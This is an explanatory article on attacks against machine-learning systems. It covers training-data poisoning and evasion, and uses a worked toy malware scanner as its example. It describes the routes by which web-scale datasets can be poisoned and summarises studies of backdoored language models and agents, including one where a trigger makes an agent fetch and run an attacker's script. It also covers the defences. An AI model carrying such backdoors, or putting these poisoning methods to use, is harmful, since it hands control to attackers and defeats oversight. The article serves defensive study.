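# Attacks on machine learning in training and in operation, and how leaked training data helps attackers

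## How a model is trained and used, and what an attacker can reach

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. A machine-learning model gets its rules from examples, whereas programmers write the rules of ordinary software by hand. This lets an attacker interfere in two ways. Poisoning corrupts the examples so that the model learns something false. It happens in the training phase, when developers collect data and fit the model to it. In evasion, the attacker leaves the model unchanged but gives it an input designed to produce a wrong result. This happens in the operational phase, when the finished model receives inputs from the world. Poisoning or evasion has worked against spam filters, malware detectors, face recognition systems and chatbots.

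Training data are also useful to an attacker who never alters them. Someone with a copy can train a similar model, test attacks on it in private, and then use the successful ones against the real system. How much a leak helps depends on what the attacker could have learned without it.

### A model with eight training files

Suppose a scanner measures two features of each computer file to decide whether the file is malicious. A feature is a number that describes an input. Here the features, x and y, might be counts of two kinds of suspicious instruction. The developers have collected eight files and know which are malicious.

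| Label | Training files (x, y) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1,1), (2,1), (1,2), (2,2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Malicious | (5,5), (6,5), (5,6), (6,6) | (5.5, 5.5) |

The eight files are the training set, and "harmless" and "malicious" are their labels. The scanner assigns each new file to the class whose average is nearer. The data are invented and few enough to check by hand. Real models can have millions of features or more.

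The model's parameters are the numbers that are set during training and determine every later verdict. This model has four, the two coordinates of each average. A file is equally far from both averages when (x − 1.5)² + (y − 1.5)² = (x − 5.5)² + (y − 5.5)². The squared terms cancel, leaving 8x + 8y = 56, or x + y = 7. That line is the decision boundary, where the verdict changes. A file at (3,3) falls on the harmless side and a file at (4,4) on the malicious side.

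An average can be calculated with a simple formula. Most large models have no such formula for their parameters, so training is a search that starts from a poor guess and improves it. The search uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the current parameters fit the training set. Suppose the developers did not know how to average and guessed that the centre of the harmless files was (0,0). A natural loss is the sum of the squared distances from the four harmless files to the guess, which is 2 + 5 + 5 + 8 = 20. At (1.5,1.5) the sum is 2, the lowest possible value.

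The search uses the gradient to get from one to the other. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter rises. At (0,0) both slopes are −12, so raising either coordinate lowers the loss. The usual method, gradient descent, moves each parameter downhill by a small multiple of its slope, then recomputes the slopes and repeats. With a multiple of 0.1, each coordinate of the guess goes from 0 to 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.488, and closes in on 1.5. Developers train neural networks in much the same way, on a far larger scale. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, to make the best use of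 its computing budget. An attacker can use the same calculus for evasion by taking slopes with respect to the input and leaving the parameters unchanged.

The boundary doesn't have to lie at x + y = 7. The harmless files have sums from 2 to 4 and the malicious ones from 10 to 12, so x + y = 5 and x + y = 9 would also sort all eight files correctly. The averaging rule puts the line in the middle of a gap where the developers have no data. If their test files resemble their training files, the scanner will score 100% wherever in the gap the line runs, so the score won't measure how well it handles the files an attacker is likely to build, which lie in the gap. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out more generally in *SoK*, a survey of machine learning security, that accuracy is an average over the inputs that usually turn up, so a model can score very well and still be badly wrong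 where inputs are rare.

### From collection to retraining

Developers first collect raw data, which for the scanner means files, and a person or a program labels it. Software then turns each item into features, and the training algorithm fits the parameters. Next the developers measure accuracy on a test set, which must share no items with the training set, because otherwise a model that had only memorised its examples could score very well. If the score is good enough, they deploy the model. After that the parameters stay fixed, and the model computes a verdict for each new input.

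All of this assumes that later inputs will come from the same source as the training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues call this assumption stationarity in *The security of machine learning* (2010), and note that an attacker with some control over either the training data or the later inputs can easily break it. Papernot and colleagues trace most attacks to violations of this assumption. Poisoning changes the training data and evasion changes the later inputs, so the two no longer match.

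Few deployed models stay fixed. Spammers change their wording and malware authors change their code, so developers retrain their models, often on inputs received in operation. Some systems learn online, updating their parameters continually as new data arrive. Anyone who can send such a system an input, or send one to a model that is later retrained, may be supplying some of its next training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, warned that online learning could make it easier to mis-train a system and that a gradual attack might be hard to detect. The real cases that Vassilev and colleagues collect fit the warning. Attackers sent poisoned data to Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal after release, counting on the models to keep updating.

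Several organisations may be involved in training and deploying a large generative model. One company pre-trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model for others to build on, using data from across the internet. Another may fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, and a third may build it into a product. Each stage has its own data, which different people can read or change. The finished product may also look up documents while it answers a question. These documents are inputs rather than training data, because they do not change the model's parameters, but an attacker who can edit them can still attack the model through them.

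### What an attacker can reach

Along this sequence an attacker may gain five kinds of access. The table gives their meaning for the file scanner.

| Access | Where the attacker gets it | What it allows against the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Write to the training data | Collection, labelling, retraining | Shifting the averages, and the boundary with them |
| Read the training data | Any stored copy, at any time | Computing the averages and the boundary, which stay where they are |
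| Read the model | Stored parameters, or a copy of the program | Knowing the boundary exactly, without seeing the eight files |
| Query the model | The operational phase | Sending trial files and working out the boundary from the verdicts |
| Control an input | The operational phase | Submitting a malicious file altered to land on the harmless side |

An attacker who can control an input can often query the model too, but not always. A spammer, for example, controls every message sent but may never learn which ones the filter stopped. Control of an input is also usually partial. The attacker writes the file but can't set x and y directly, and the file must still do its damage after the changes that lower them.

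The difference between reading training data and writing to it matters most for judging a leak. According to Papernot and colleagues, attackers use read access to mimic a model and write access to corrupt it. Either can occur without the other. Whoever sent the misleading ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a public sharing platform, did not need to see the rest of the collection. A thief with a stolen backup can read every record but cannot change any. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an attacker who eavesdrops on a network during the weeks when an intrusion detector gathers its training traffic. That attacker may obtain the whole training set without affecting what the detector learns.

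Reading the training data changes neither the data nor the model's parameters, so no test of the model can reveal a leak. Poisoning leaves a trace in the data and usually in the parameters, even if nobody finds it. Developers who find poisoned records can delete them and retrain, but after a leak, retraining the scanner on the same eight files would only reproduce the boundary that the thief has already worked out.

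For the scanner, leaking the data amounts to leaking the model, because anyone with the eight files and the averaging rule can derive x + y = 7 exactly. A leak of the model does not expose the data, since infinitely many sets of files have the average (1.5, 1.5) and the set the developers used cannot be determined from the four parameters. Both claims hold less strictly for neural networks. Training usually starts from random values, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters, and a thief who trains on stolen data gets a similar model rather than an identical one. Large networks also memorise some of their training examples, so a stolen model can reveal part of its data.

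Reading the training data can also help an attacker poison it. Many of the poisoning attacks in the survey by Papernot and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the training set and the learning algorithm, because the attacker needs both to calculate which false records would do the most damage.

### How NIST classifies attacks

Vassilev and colleagues wrote their 2025 taxonomy to give the field a common vocabulary. They sort attacks by phase (the training stage or the deployment stage) and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

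The taxonomy has three goals for attacks on predictive systems, such as the scanner. An availability breakdown denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. For generative systems, the taxonomy also includes misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model's outputs. An attack's goal is largely independent of its phase. For example, poisoning can make a filter useless to everyone or make it pass one particular message.

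The taxonomy for predictive systems lists six entries under capability. With training data control, the attacker can insert or modify training examples. Model control lets the attacker change the parameters, and source code control lets the attacker change the learning software. Testing data control means altering the inputs to a deployed model, and query access means sending inputs and receiving predictions. The sixth entry, label limit, is a restriction on attackers who can add examples but cannot choose their labels. An attack may need more than one capability. To use a backdoor, for example, an attacker first poisons the training data so that the model learns a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, and later adds that trigger to an input. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other attack that requires control of both training and testing data. For generative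 models they also list resource control, which is the ability to edit documents or web pages that the model will process during use.

The taxonomy classes the ability to read training data as part of an attacker's knowledge rather than as one of these capabilities. According to the taxonomy, access to data, code or parameters may be crucial for stronger attacks, even when the attacker cannot modify any of them. A security review that checks only the listed capabilities could therefore miss a leak.

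Attacks fall into three categories according to how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, its architecture (the structure of the model) and its training settings. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internal workings but may be able to query it. In a gray-box attack, the attacker's knowledge falls between these two extremes.

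Under these definitions, a thief who has the training data but not the parameters falls in the gray range. Papernot and colleagues define knowledge of the training data as white-box, but their overview of published attacks lists attackers who have the training data and cannot see the model as black-box. The simplest way to distinguish a data leak from a model leak is to classify attacks only by whether the attacker has the parameters. An attack made without them is then black-box, however much data the attacker has.

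On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the 2025 edition, open for comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which are models that take actions such as browsing the web or running code. It still classifies attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The division by phase is much older than either edition. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues separated causative attacks, which alter training through influence over the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and discover information by probing the system or analysing it offline. They also classified attacks by whether they target integrity or availability, and by whether they concern one particular input or a broad class of them. These three distinctions give eight classes, which their 2010 paper illustrates with spam. In a causative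 attack, a spammer selling watches might first send innocuous messages that contain the same words as the sales pitch in a different order, so that the filter learns to accept them. Disguising the pitch itself would be an exploratory attack. Causative attacks on data are now called poisoning, and evasion is only one kind of exploratory attack. Neither paper yet included privacy among the attacker's goals.

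In this older scheme, leaked training data falls on the exploratory side, as material for offline analysis. The 2006 paper questions how much such a leak matters. It argues that an attacker who knows anything about the problem already knows some of what the training set contains, so the benefit of keeping it secret is unclear. The file scanner example partly supports this. Someone who gathered a few new ordinary files and a few new pieces of malware, and averaged each group, would probably draw a line close to x + y = 7 without stealing anything.

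## Poisoning: corrupting the data a model learns from

An attacker who can write to the training data can move the scanner's boundary with a few well-placed records instead of having to find it. The developers then train on the altered data as usual and deploy the resulting model.

### Two optimisation problems, one inside the other

The attacker picks some data, and the trainer then fits the model to everything in the training set, including the attacker's part. Written as a formula, the attacker's problem is to

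choose P to maximise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P), and |P| ≤ b.

D is the clean training set, P is the set of records the attacker adds, and D ∪ P is the combined set. The model's parameters are θ and the loss is L. The trained model is θ*, and A measures how well it serves the attacker. |P| is the number of records in P, and b is the most the attacker can add. Many papers instead give this budget as a share of the training set, usually written ε.

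In principle, the attacker has to train a new model to score each candidate P, which takes little compute for the scanner but a prohibitive amount for a large language model. Recent experiments on language models mostly skip the optimisation. Researchers write plausible poison by hand or have another model write it, and it often works anyway.

The kind of attack depends on the choice of A. An attacker who wants to make the model useless sets A to the model's average error on ordinary inputs. For an attacker who wants one particular file to get through, A depends only on how the model classifies that file. For a backdoor, A is the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. The backdoor attacker also wants the model to behave normally on all other inputs, so that tests without the trigger show nothing wrong.

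Attacks on a model's overall quality have the clearest mathematics. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) write the training loss as a mixture, (1 − ε)L_clean + εL_poison, where ε is the poison's share. If both losses are smooth and the clean model is at a minimum of the clean loss, a small ε moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. The slope of the clean loss is zero at that minimum, so the extra error on clean data grows only as ε², and halving the poison would quarter the damage. In their own training runs, however, the damage grew as a non-integer power of ε, and the exponent varied with model size and training time. They explain this with data in which rare examples carry much of the signal. In their theory the exponent can fall below 2, in which case small amounts of poison would do more harm than the smooth case predicts.

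### Moving the scanner's boundary

If the attacker adds files at (8,8) labelled "harmless" to the scanner's training set, each one moves the harmless average towards the malicious files.

| False files at (8,8) | Harmless average | Boundary | Malicious file at (5,5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.5, 1.5) | x + y = 7 | Caught |
| 1 | (2.8, 2.8) | x + y = 8.3 | Caught |
| 2 | (3.67, 3.67) | x + y = 9.17 | Caught |
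| 3 | (4.29, 4.29) | x + y = 9.79 | Caught |
| 4 | (4.75, 4.75) | x + y = 10.25 | Passes |

After the fourth false file, the malicious file at (5,5) passes without any alteration. The scanner still classifies the other seven original files correctly.

A simple outlier check would stop this, provided the developers compare new files with ones they already trust. The four original harmless files each lie about 0.7 from their average, and (8,8) lies 9.2 away. If the developers run the check only after all four false files are in, the harmless average has already moved to (4.75, 4.75). The false files are then 4.6 from it and the genuine file at (1,1) is 5.3 away, so the check would throw out a genuine file first. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) lists filters like this one, which measure distance from the centre of a class, and filters that look for records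 unlike their neighbours.

An attacker who accepts a smaller effect can get past even the early check. Adding nine files at (3,3), labelled harmless, would move the boundary to about 8.04. The clean scanner also classifies a file at (3,3) as harmless, and its nearest neighbour in the training set is the harmless file at (2,2). A malicious file at (4,4), which the clean scanner catches, would then pass. The poisoned scanner would still classify all eight original files correctly, so measured accuracy would stay at 100%. The developers could tighten the check until it rejected files at (3,3), but it would then also reject real files that are slightly unusual.

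An attacker can also poison the data without a false label. If the file at (8,8) is malware labeled harmless, an analyst who opens it can discover that the label is wrong. The attacker could instead write a harmless program stuffed with the instructions the scanner counts. Its label would be correct, and the boundary would move just as far. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning.

Correctly labelled files can also plant a backdoor. Suppose the scanner has a third feature, z, that counts some rare string and is zero in all eight original files. The attacker submits four harmless files that copy x and y from the original harmless four but have z = 5. Averaging now gives the boundary 8x + 8y − 5z = 49.75. For files without the string, the boundary is roughly x + y = 6.2, and the scanner classifies all eight original files correctly. For files with ten copies of the string, it is roughly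 x + y = 12.5, so even the malicious file at (6,6) passes if the attacker adds those copies. Someone watching z would notice the four odd files, but a large model has far too many features to watch, and many legitimate records contain something rare.

Attackers can also poison language models with training answers that are neither harmful nor correct. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, added a one-word trigger to harmful questions and paired them with the single-word answer "Sure". About 50 such examples were enough for the attack to work in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 records. Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters then gave harmful answers to up to about 80% of new harmful questions that contained the trigger. GPT-3.5 tended to answer only "Sure". A filter that looks for harmful answers would miss these training examples. The harmful questions are visible, but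 ordinary safety training also uses such questions to teach refusal.

### How outsiders reach the training data

Web-scale datasets made poisoning possible for people with no access to the developer's systems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two routes, one of which exploits datasets that are only lists of web addresses, whose contents each user downloads separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what later users receive. Checking each file against a previously recorded hash (a digital fingerprint) would expose the change. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), control of 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M would have cost about $60.

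The other route exploits Wikipedia snapshots. The snapshot process visited articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out to the minute when it would copy a page, and edit that page just before. The snapshot would keep the edit even if volunteers soon undid it. Souly, Rando and colleagues report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that Carlini and colleagues argued an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus.

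Comment sections give attackers more places to insert text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text an attacker tried to post on a random web page would reach a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4%. In simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the quality and language filters. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take attempts on about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage, or about 6,300 if the attacker targeted only pages with comments.

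That estimate has weaknesses. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, where spam protection might block many comments, and they tested only one developer's published filters. Their inserted comments averaged under 40 words, while the figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues' experiments with much longer documents. Graf and colleagues also ruled out advertisements as a route, because ad text never reaches the crawler's plain-text output.

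Fewer people supply fine-tuning data, and each can supply more of it. Developers buy it from contractors or collect it from users, who mark the better of two answers. Anyone whose ratings are used in training can poison the data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoning in both fine-tuning and the preference training that follows. The fine-tuning set included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these, about 90, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger. Later training on clean preferences reduced that rate to almost zero.

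The backdoor was dormant, though, and more poisoned data reactivated it. With only 0.5% of the refusal examples poisoned, reversing up to 1% of the preference pairs brought the success rate near 100%. When the developers instead trained a separate reward model on the preferences, reversing 5% of the pairs had little effect alone but succeeded on a model that had already been poisoned. A reviewer who tested the two suppliers separately could therefore approve both and miss the combined attack.

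### How many documents it takes

Earlier studies of pre-training poisoning assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. That would make larger models harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested this assumption.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then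 400 to 900 random tokens.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text, and 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. A hundred documents didn't work. The attack worked equally well on the smallest model, where the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and on the 13-billion-parameter model, where they made up 0.00016%, a share about twenty times smaller.

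Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples the model saw, although packing many of them into one training step made each less effective. In fine-tuning, they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

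The threshold for this gibberish backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but another behaviour could need many more. Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the corpus themselves, and they didn't test whether their pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the Pythia runs, further clean training slowly weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones.

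Tan and colleagues' threshold of about 50 examples supports the idea that poisoning takes a constant number of examples, but not all poisoning works this way. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a target such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism and had it write short, ordinary answers. They removed every visible reference to the target, but models fine-tuned on the answers still came to favour it. Here the percentage of poisoned examples mattered. In the Catholicism tests, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A plausible reason is that clean examples don't contain a backdoor's rare trigger, so training on them doesn't counteract the backdoor, but it does counteract a general preference.

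Adding clean data can even make poison stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another copy of the model, which had been told to answer only in German. Every request for a list came from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean lists, requested by other users or with no name given, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

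They explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned records, the task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can't learn which of them goes with the hidden trait. Clean records contain the task without the trigger, so the model learns to associate the trait with the trigger. The effect also occurs outside language models. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, clean data raised the backdoor's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

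### A backdoor that survives training as an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later clean training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put each model through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was an instruction to download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker could replace that script at any time, so one fixed command would give lasting control of the machine.

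The attack's success rate depended heavily on the type of trigger. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's own staff would supply in normal use. The researchers tried each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. At 4 billion parameters, the file path succeeded on 92.7% of prompts and the rare string on 10.5%. The file path's success rate was lower in smaller models, at 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion.

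Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, which reached only 3.2% with the file path at the largest size. This is bad for defenders, since transcripts are easier to filter. Tests without a trigger showed almost no sign of the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one scored 58.3%.

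This doesn't show that 250 documents can take over an agent. A poisoning rate of 0.1% meant roughly half a million documents. When the trigger was the rare string, cutting the number to 2,500 lowered the attack's success rate from 20.0% to 1.4%, in single runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. Hu and colleagues did not report results at such low poisoning rates for the file path, the stronger trigger. They tested only a fixed command, not behaviour that adapts to the machine it is on.

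Evidence on whether later training removes poison is mixed. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 1.3-billion-parameter model's training tokens to make it favour one company over a rival. The model's preference rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training, and larger models retained a smaller share of the effect. Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained a larger share. Perhaps later training includes evidence against a general preference but none against a command tied to an unusual trigger. Neither study tested that explanation.

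### Filtering and robust training

A filter that removes 99% of poisoned records can still let through enough for an attack to succeed. If 250 poisoned documents are enough, an attacker facing that filter needs to submit 25,000, a hundred times as many as without it. That increase may or may not be enough to prevent the attack. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports results for a voice-command filter that usually removed over 98% of the poison and at most 8% of the good data. In one test, it removed 99% of the poison but left 54 poisoned recordings, when a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate jump.

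Filters also depend on what the defender already knows. According to *SAGE* (2026), some rely on every label in the training set being correct, and others need a verified clean sample for comparison. One such filter, De-Pois, uses 20% of the training data as its trusted sample by default, and its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that fraction shrank towards 0.5%. Another detector performed worse than chance with a single poisoned image among 100 trusted ones. Filters without a trusted sample tend to discard a lot of good data. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that filtering remains largely ineffective against clean-label and other stealthy poison.

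To help the defender, Draganov and colleagues told a language model exactly how their attack worked and what its target was, then used it as a filter. They also had a model paraphrase every answer. None of the 11 defences they tested on the data reliably stopped the attack. Their main datasets were entirely poisoned, which is more control than most attackers will have. The result is still strong evidence against relying on filtering alone, because no individual record contained anything objectionable. Clarke and colleagues' experiments support the same conclusion. The harm depended on the mixture of records, so a reviewer could judge each poisoned record correctly and still miss it.

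Robust training limits the influence of any poison that gets into the data. If the scanner used medians instead of averages, the boundary would stay at x + y = 7.5 with up to three false files at (8,8). A fourth would make half of the "harmless" class false and move the boundary to 10.5, slightly worse than with averages. Another method is to train several models on separate parts of the data and look for disagreement, since a bad record can affect only the model trained on its part. Both methods rely on honest records outnumbering false ones. They work poorly against a backdoor because all the records that contain the trigger are the attacker's.

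### Looking for a backdoor in the finished model

A team that buys a fine-tuned model has no training data to filter. It can test the model, but a test reveals a backdoor only if an input contains the trigger. In February 2026 Microsoft released *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, which describes a scanner that searches for the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training data, so the scanner prompts the model with formatting symbols from its chat template, collects the output, and tests fragments of it as possible triggers. A real trigger makes the output unusually predictable and draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt.

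Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that its scanner had low false-positive rates on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Memorised poison may also appear only rarely in a model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to it.

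Reading a model's parameters directly avoids having to guess the trigger. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, compared small models before and after fine-tuning and listed the words that the change affected most. Bulut then gave a language model the list and a statement of the fine-tuning's purpose. It flagged 40 of the 47 models that had a backdoor redirecting web requests, and 7 of the 320 clean ones. If one supplied model in 1,000 had such a backdoor, about one flag in 27 would be correct, so a flag justifies investigating a model but doesn't establish that it has a backdoor.

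The method found none of 48 backdoors in adapters, which are small add-ons that many teams use in place of full fine-tuning. The same reviewer did better with a summary made by running both versions on six example tasks, catching 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the check, but Khilar (2026) did in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A method that read trigger words from the parameters recovered none of 16 once the attacker trained the model in a way that avoided the part the method scanned.

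Retraining on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), 5,000 further steps of clean training cut a backdoor's success rate in a robot-control model only from 86.4% to 73.4%, and some of that drop probably came from the robot getting worse at its tasks in general. If developers can't show that a model is clean, they can still restrict what it does. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating agents from sensitive systems and requiring approval for risky commands. These measures work regardless of the trigger.

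### Judging exposure

A reviewer can start by listing every source of training data, who can write to each one, and how many records one person could add. If a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on 20,000 records, for example, the reviewer would estimate how many of those could come from one person.

| Source | Records | Who can write to it | One person's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 12,000 | 24 people, in equal parts | 500 records, or 2.5% |
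| Customer ratings | 6,000 | Anyone with an account, with no limit | Up to 6,000 records, or 30% |
| Staff | 2,000 | 10 people, in equal parts | 200 records, or 1% |

Every row is well above the about 50 examples that Tan and colleagues needed, even those for contractors and staff, whose shares look small. The company would have to spread the contract work over 240 people to bring each person's share down to 50 examples. Customer ratings are the worst exposure and the easiest to reduce. With a limit of five ratings per account, an attacker would need ten accounts to place 50 records, which is a real obstacle only if accounts are hard to open.

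Fifty isn't a safe limit, because Sanderson and colleagues' two-stage attack needed only about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples, along with the reversed preferences. For anyone who can write to more than one source, the reviewer should therefore add up what that person could contribute across all of them. The count also depends on provenance records, which show where each item came from and later let the developers remove one contributor's work. If the company builds on someone else's pre-trained model, it can't count the contributors to the original corpus. It has to ask the supplier what went in and how it was filtered, and otherwise assume that anyone able to post on the web could have contributed.

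The company can also measure its exposure by training a trial copy of the model on data that includes as many poisoned records as one contributor could supply. These records can plant a harmless backdoor, such as a fixed phrase that the model produces after an invented word. The trial should use the full mixture of data, because in Clarke and colleagues' experiments the same poisoned records had no effect on their own.

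## Evasion: deceiving a model after it is deployed

In evasion, the attacker changes an input that the model handles correctly until the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers had shown by 2004 that such inputs could get past simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found how to make them for neural networks using gradients.

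### A search for a small change

Instead of adjusting the parameters to lower the loss, the attacker adjusts the input to raise it:

choose δ to maximise L(θ; v + δ, c), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here v is the original input, written as a list of features, c is its correct label, and δ lists the change to each feature. The trained parameters θ are now constants. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size allowed. (Papers on evasion use ε for this limit, which is unrelated to the share of poisoned data.) Evasion takes far less computation than poisoning, because testing a change means running the finished model once instead of retraining it.

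The simplest solution is the one-step gradient-sign attack:

v′ = v + ε · sign(∇ᵥL(θ; v, c)).

∇ᵥL is the gradient with respect to the input, with one slope for each feature. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1, so every feature changes by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that this is exactly the best change if the loss is a linear function of the input. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so a change too small to see can still have a large total effect.

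The file scanner's score is a straight-line function, 8x + 8y − 56, which is positive for files it labels malicious. For a malicious file, the loss can be the negative of this score. Both slopes are then −8, so the attack lowers both features by ε. With ε = 1.5, the malicious file at (5,5) moves to (3.5,3.5), which is on the boundary. If the attacker lowers each feature by slightly more than 1.5, the file passes. The model has not changed and still catches the original file.

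One step is enough here because the slopes are the same everywhere. In a neural network they change as the input moves, and a long step can overshoot. If the loss rises over the first unit of movement and then falls, a step of 2 lands beyond the peak, while steps of 0.5 can stop near it. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many short steps:

vₜ₊₁ = Clip(vₜ + α · sign(∇ᵥL(θ; vₜ, c))).

vₜ is the altered input after t steps, and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. Clip pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value, or out of its valid range. The search starts from a random point within the limit, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as a significant improvement on starting from the original input. They report that the one-step attack is cheap but often fails, especially when the defender expects it, whereas the repeated version almost always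 succeeds if it runs for long enough. It can also aim for a particular wrong answer, by lowering the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

### What counts as small

The size of a change depends on how the tester measures it. These are the smallest changes that bring the file at (5,5) to the scanner's boundary:

| Measure | What it counts | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
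| l∞ | The largest change to any feature | 1.5 (both features fall by 1.5) |
| l2 | Straight-line distance | 2.12 (both features fall by 1.5) |
| l1 | The sum of all the changes | 3 (divided in any way) |
| l0 | The number of features changed | 1 (x falls by 3) |

Most image tests use the l∞ norm with a limit of 4/255 or 8/255, so no colour value can change by more than 4 or 8 of its 255 steps. The limit stands in for the requirement that a person would still give the picture the same label, which is harder to define precisely.

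An altered file must still work as a program. If x and y are counts of instructions, the attacker can't remove one and a half of each. To get the sum below 7, the attacker has to remove four instructions, and if the malware needs at least four of each kind, no working version can evade the scanner. In other ways the attacker has more freedom than the measures allow. Malware authors can often add large amounts of unused code freely, which would defeat a scanner that measured the proportion of suspicious instructions instead of their number. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which attacks borrowed from image research produced inputs that could not exist as real traffic.

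For text, distance is an even worse guide to whether the meaning has changed, since changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker who alters a physical object cannot set the image's pixels directly. The change has to work across different camera angles, distances and lighting, so it is usually large and visible. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames, and road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers.

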